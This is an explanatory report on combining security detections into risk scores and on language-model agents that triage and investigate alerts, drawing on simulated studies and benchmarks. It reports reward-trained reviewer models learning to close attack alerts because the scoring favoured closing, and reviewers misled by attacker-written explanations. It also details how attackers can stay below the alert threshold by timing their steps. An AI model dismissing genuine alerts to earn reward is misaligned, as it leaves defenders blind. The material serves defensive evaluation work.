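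Each signal has a score s between 0 and 1 for how suspicious the event is. Canale reduces the score if the detector fires often:

w = s / (1 + f / 10).

Here f is the number of times a day that the detector fires across the company. Ten firings a day halve the score, and 90 leave a tenth of it. The system then uses the weight w to update the agent's risk r, which starts at 0:

r ← 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w).

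The arrow means that the result replaces the old value of r. This rule, known as noisy-OR, moves the risk towards 1 with each signal but never past it. For the release agent, it gives these values:

| Signal | s | f | w | Risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prompt flood | 0.6 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| token on a new network | 0.7 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| unusual secret reads | 0.8 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

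Canale's system raises an alert when the risk reaches 0.7 and either two or more different signals contributed or one of them weighs 0.5 or more. The three signals together reach 0.7, though none would alone.

*Do Transaction-Level and Actor-Level AML Queues Agree?* (2026), a test of methods for detecting money laundering, points out that the formula treats the signals as independent evidence. The signals often aren't independent. The Saturday data-centre move would trigger the same three detectors and also reach 0.83, even though all three signals came from one event. An analyst would still need the change ticket to dismiss the alert.

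Overlapping rules cause a similar error. If one rule counts prompts and another looks for repeated requests, a single flood of prompts triggers both. If each rule has a weight of 0.20, the flood adds 0.36 to an agent's risk instead of 0.20. The company can reduce this double counting by requiring signals from separate detectors, not just separate rules. When Canale did so with a basic version of noisy-OR, false positives fell from 290 to 78 a day and recall fell only from 62% to 58%.

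### How much the weights matter

Canale compared several ways of combining the same signals. The simulated company produces about 415,000 events a day in 35 logs, and the attacks are of 26 types, from stolen accounts to services that copy data they shouldn't. The results are averages over ten simulated runs of 36 hours each:

| Method | False positives a day | Recall | Recall within ten false positives a day |
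|---|---|---|---|
| use only the strongest signal | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| add the signals up | 399 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| noisy-OR with a mild discount for frequent signals | 290 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| noisy-OR with the discount above | 30 | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The last two methods find the same share of attacks in total, but the steeper discount puts far more of them near the top of the list. The milder discount divides the score by 1 + log(1 + f). If a detector fires 1,000 times a day and gives a score of 0.8, the mild formula (with natural logarithms) leaves a weight of 0.10 and the steep one leaves 0.008. Ignoring the passage of time, 12 such signals would take an agent's risk past 0.7 under the mild formula, and about 150 would under the steep one. The steep formula therefore makes a noisy detector much less likely to push harmless agents up the list.

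The discount can also hide an attack during a busy period. Suppose the company counts f over the past 24 hours, and a migration makes the secrets detector fire 30 times instead of 2. The detector's weight for the release agent falls from 0.67 to 0.20, and the three signals together give a risk of only 0.58. That would spare analysts many false alarms about the migration, but an attacker who stole secrets during it would raise no alert. A long-term average for f avoids this problem but brings the false alarms back.

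A separate test gives some support for combining signals, though less for relying on rarity. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, ranked the alerts in eight datasets by five simple properties. Seven datasets came from test networks with simulated users, and the other recorded a simulated attack amid a real company's ordinary activity. The measure is again AUC, where 0.5 is chance:

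| Alerts ranked by | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| variety of detection rules that fired on the same machine within an hour | 0.87 |
| number of alerts on the same machine within a minute | 0.81 |
| severity level of the rule | 0.72 |
| irregular timing | 0.57 |
| rarity of the alert type | 0.48 |
| weighted average of all five | 0.92 |

To test the weighted average fairly, Uetz and colleagues set its weights for each dataset using only the other seven. Variety received the largest weight. For the release agent, this suggests that one alarm from each of three detectors deserves more attention than 30 alarms from the same detector. This result supports Canale's requirement for two different signals.

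Rarity did no better than chance, although Canale found it very useful. One reason is that attacks caused most of the alerts in some of these datasets, up to 98%, so ranking by rarity put the attacks last. Rarity scored 0.99 in a dataset where attacks caused only 44 of 9,186 alerts, but 0.40 in another where attacks were also uncommon, so the share of attacks doesn't fully explain the difference. Canale also uses rarity to adjust other scores instead of ranking by it alone. A company should test the discount on its own alerts before relying on it.

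A high AUC also doesn't guarantee a manageable number of alerts. In the dataset with 44 attack alerts, the weighted average put 43 of them in the top tenth of the list, but that tenth also held about 875 false alerts from less than four days, roughly 225 a day. In a quieter dataset covering 27 days, the top tenth held 50 of the 51 attack alerts and about five false alerts a day, which a small team could read.

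The best results also require a delay, because the scoring method counts alerts from both before and after the one being scored. With a one-hour window, the system has to wait 30 minutes to give a final score. When Uetz and colleagues used only earlier alerts, the mean AUC fell to 0.75.

### Risk that fades with time

If risk never declined, every busy agent would eventually collect enough harmless signals to raise an alert. Canale therefore halves an identity's risk every six hours. This lets a patient attacker escape. Suppose the prompt flood and the new network have brought the release agent's risk to 0.48, and the attacker then waits 24 hours before reading the secrets. Four half-lives have passed, so the risk has fallen to

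0.48 / 2⁴ = 0.03.

The secret reads then raise it to

1 − (1 − 0.03)(1 − 0.67) ≈ 0.68,

just below the alert level of 0.7. In this example, any wait longer than about 13 and a half hours is enough.

With a half-life of 24 hours, the earlier signals would still contribute 0.24 to the risk, and the secret reads would bring it to 0.75 and raise an alert. But harmless signals would last longer too. When Canale lengthened the half-life from one hour to 24, false positives rose from 9.7 to 120 a day. With false positives limited to ten a day, recall fell from 0.56 to 0.33, because harmless evidence built up faster than evidence of attacks.

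Canale recommends a short half-life with a separate detector for slow attacks. The cumulative-sum test for new secrets could be that detector, and the company could feed its alarms into the risk score. If the test fires once a day across the company and its alarms score 0.9, each alarm has a weight of 0.82 and raises an alert on its own. At a company with 1,000 agents, the test might raise five or six false alarms a day, and the weight would fall to about 0.58. The attacker would then escape unless another signal arrived at about the same time, so a large company may prefer to give the test its own share of the alert budget.

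### Linked identities

An attacker may also divide the evidence between identities, for example by using Lindqvist's account for one step and the release agent for the next. To find such attacks, Canale's system builds a graph linking people, devices, services and data that appear together in log events. When a signal concerns one of them, the system adds 40% of the signal's weight to the risk of each direct neighbour.

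Suppose the release agent's secret reads, with a weight of 0.67, took place on Lindqvist's behalf. They add 0.27 to his own risk. If his account then signs in from an unknown device, a signal with a weight of 0.60, his risk becomes

1 − (1 − 0.27)(1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.71,

and the system raises an alert. Without the link, his risk would have stopped at 0.60.

A suspicious neighbour is sometimes only weak evidence of risk. Every agent at the company uses the secret store, so if the store passed risk on, one suspicious agent would make all the others look suspicious. Canale's system therefore passes no risk through anything with more than 150 neighbours. In an early version, lowering this limit to 50 cut false positives from 633 to 368 a day but reduced recall from 76% to 70%.

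To measure what the links contribute, Canale kept the same attacks and signals and removed only the sharing of risk. The signals came from behaviour baselines and from rules with exceptions for known harmless activity. Both versions had a limit of ten false positives a day:

| Attacks | Recall without links | Recall with links |
|---|---|---|
| 121 that crossed two or more layers of the company's systems | 0.62 | 0.81 |
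| 238 that stayed within one layer | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The links help most where the evidence is scattered. They should therefore be useful against an attack that combines a prompt flood, a stolen token and secret reads, but much less useful against a replay that appears in only one service's log.

Sharing risk also gives analysts more to read. At its own alert threshold, the linked version raised 19 false positives a day, compared with 11 for the version without links. A dossier contains all the alerts about one identity within 24 hours, and the linked version opened about twice as many dossiers for each attack it detected (4.3 compared with 2.2). Analysts might read separate dossiers for the agent, Lindqvist and his laptop before realising that all three belong together. Canale suggests merging connected dossiers into one incident but did not test this.

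The comparison between methods depends on how analysts work. If they read only the ten highest-scored dossiers each day, they find 46% of the attacks with linked scores, 21% with unlinked scores and 25% with the rules alone. By this measure, combining signals without links is slightly worse than using the rules alone, although it was better when Canale counted individual alerts (0.63 compared with 0.52).

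Combining signals doesn't solve the problem of growth either. In one of Canale's systems, which sends severe alarms directly to analysts and combines the rest, recall within the budget fell from 0.62 to 0.32 when the company had ten times as many people and ten times as much traffic. The attacks were as easy to detect as before, but more harmless activity competed with them for the same ten places.

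### Language models that review alerts

A language model can screen the combined alerts before an analyst reads them. In Canale's tests, the model receives the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and facts such as a person's usual working hours. It classifies the activity as malicious, benign or in need of review, and gives a confidence score. If it classifies the activity as benign with a confidence of at least 0.7, the system closes the alert without showing it to an analyst.

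An attack can raise several alerts, so it disappears from the analysts' list only if the model closes all of them. Before the review, the system had detected 39 of the 73 attacks in this test. The results were:

| Reviewer | False positives a day | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|
| none | 32.7 | 0 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small, fast model | 2.7 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 4, a larger model | 3.3 | 12 of 39 |
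| flash-lite with a fixed policy | 7.3 | 11 of 39 |

The models removed about 90% of the false positives but also lost 31 to 44% of the detected attacks. A company that looked only at the shorter list would think the review had worked well. Explanations written by an attacker can also mislead the reviewer.

The fixed policy is ordinary code that limits which alerts the model may close. An alert can be closed only if the model's stated confidence is at least 0.9 and the alert's risk is below 0.9. This recovered six of the 17 attacks that flash-lite had lost, but added 4.6 false positives a day.

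A more complete system was better at keeping attacks from being filtered out. It used linked scores and sent rare and severe alarms, along with any alert whose risk was at least 0.9, straight to analysts. Over three simulated two-day periods, it detected 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's output, and only 25 depended on it. Gemini 4 filtered out none of the 25 and cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

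This happened because each attack had raised more than one alert through its links to other identities, not because Gemini 4 had become a more careful reviewer. It still closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of attacks. The duplicate alerts that give analysts extra dossiers therefore also protect them from the model's mistakes, but not completely, since the model missed four attacks in three further simulated periods.

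The policy should not rely too heavily on the model's stated confidence. Canale also trained a small alert-review model that a company could run on its own machines. It gave a confidence of 0.9 in every answer because all its training examples did, so the confidence limit never stopped it from closing an alert. In the complete system, it missed 15 of the 25 attacks whose detection depended on its review.

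Training by reward can make a reviewer too willing to close alerts. Canale gave the small model 1 point for closing a false positive and −1 for closing an attack. Sending an alert for review scored 0.5 if it was an attack and 0 otherwise. If p is the probability that an alert is an attack, closing it scores (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p on average, and sending it for review scores 0.5p. Closing therefore scores higher whenever p is below 0.4, although few security teams would ignore an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack.

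Before training with rewards of this kind, the model closed 36% of alerts about attack types missing from its training. Afterwards, it closed between 43% and 86% of them in all six runs. The scoring may have caused this, but raising the penalty for closing an attack to 5 points helped in one run and not in another. A second round of ordinary training on labelled examples reduced the share to 13%.

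*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness when models could search the logs themselves. The study tested five common designs for alert-reviewing agents on 1,247 alerts from a simulated company network, 225 of which came from an attack. The designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

Empty search results help explain the misses. When an agent's searches around an attack alert returned nothing, four of the five designs dismissed the alert at least 88% of the time. But an empty result may mean only that the agent searched in the wrong place. For example, if the code repository doesn't log token identifiers, searching it for at-101 will find nothing even while a thief is using the token. Asking an agent to check its own answer didn't help. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions on review but made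 79 right ones wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it separately, and a third judges between them. The judge needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on, and it can start another search. This system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5 to 14.0% for the other designs. Only about a dozen of those it passed on were false.

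That result may be hard to repeat elsewhere, because the test has an unusually simple pattern. Two rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Passing on every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts without a language model. On a real network, broken links and faulty programs would also trigger these rules.

A model that can act on its judgement creates a further risk. In a simulation, Canale let flash-lite or a similar reviewer isolate an identity as soon as it was confident of an attack. This setup contained 17 attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes and left people six alerts a day to read, but two of the 16 automatic actions each day hit harmless activity, such as an engineer repairing a fault. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes but had to read 76 alerts a day.

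### Investigating slow attacks and valid credentials

Once an alert reaches an analyst, someone has to find out what else the attacker did. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Legion Security, tests how well language-model agents do this. The researchers insert 74 attack scenarios into the records of simulated companies. The agent starts each investigation with a short alert, then searches the records and writes a report.

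LEGION uses four measures. Indicators are traces that identify the attacker, such as network addresses, web domains and email addresses. In the last column, an invented attack leaves 20 events and four indicators, and an expert would draw five conclusions about it:

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| event recall | share of the attack's events that the agent's searches brought up | 18 of 20 = 0.90 |
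| findings recall | share of the expected conclusions that appear in the report | 4 of 5 = 0.80 |
| indicator recall | share of the attack's indicators that the report names | 3 of 4 = 0.75 |
| indicator precision | share of the indicators named in the report that belong to the attack | 3 of 6 = 0.50 |

Five agent designs using GPT-5.5 had an event recall of 0.89 to 0.97 and a findings recall of 0.91 to 0.96. Their indicator recall was 0.82 to 0.88, but their indicator precision was 0.61 to 0.72, so roughly three or four of every ten indicators they named were harmless. A company that blocked every address in such a report could easily cut off its own release agent or a supplier.

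When Amouyal and colleagues tripled the amount of harmless activity designed to look suspicious, one agent's event recall fell only from 0.91 to 0.90. The agents had more difficulty with longer attacks. At one simulated company, their average event recall was 0.97 for attacks lasting hours and 0.82 for those lasting days.

The agents did much worse than this average on some slow attacks. In one, the attacker sends ordinary-looking emails over several weeks to redirect a company's invoice payments, and the agents found only 37 to 76% of the events. They usually noticed the first suspicious event but did not follow the later steps in other records.

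Thefts with valid credentials were also hard to detect. When an employee downloaded many files before resigning, the agents found 50 to 66% of the events. For theft of source code, they found 56 to 83%. Each download was permitted, so the agents had to notice an unusual amount of activity or an unusual choice of files. Harvesting by the release agent poses the same problem. An investigator would probably do better with a list of the release agent's first-time reads than with a general instruction to look for suspicious events.

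LEGION doesn't test whether an agent can recognise a false alarm, because every alert comes from a real attack. It also gives the agent a starting point, which the agent may never get in a slow attack. In the example with the 24-hour wait, the release agent's risk stopped at 0.68, so no investigation would have begun. Amouyal and colleagues have not yet finished comparing the agents with human analysts, who might miss many of the same events.

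### New attack types and real logs

Most of the figures on combined scores come from a study Canale wrote alone, using a simulator, attacks and detectors that Canale also created. Canale has published the code, so others can check the work. The simulation assumes ideal records, with a log from every system and all the identifiers needed to join the logs. Removing up to 30% of those identifiers raised one combined detector's false positives only from 31 to 38 a day. Shared credentials would probably do more harm, because they put the wrong name in the log.

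Like the tuned rules, the complete system performs much worse on the ten attack types that Canale wrote after the tuning. With Gemini 4 as its reviewer, it detected 113 of 128 attacks of the older types (0.88) but only 14 of 81 of the newer ones (0.17). Combining signals can't make up for detectors that produce no signal. The average recall of about 0.6 depends on the mix of old and new types, so a company facing mostly new methods should expect lower recall.

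Canale also tried the detectors on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include authorised test attacks. Even with 100 false positives a day, the systems that combine signals produced only one correct alert. The evidence in that alert covered 19 of the 169 attacks, and the systems produced it only after Canale added another detector, a neural network trained on login patterns.

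The formula for w partly explains the failure. Employees often log in to machines they haven't used before, so the detectors for new behaviour fired 32,000 times a day. The formula therefore divided each score by 1 + 32,000/10, or about 3,200. In the simulation, other logs could supply a stronger signal about the same person, but the laboratory's data contained only logins. A company that records its agents' token use but not their prompts or secret reads would have much the same problem.

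Before relying on combined scores, a company can test them on its own logs with harmless simulated attacks added. Someone who hasn't seen the detection rules should write some of these attacks, so that they include unfamiliar methods. Canale suggests repeating such tests every night, which would also show whether a change to a rule or model had made detection worse.
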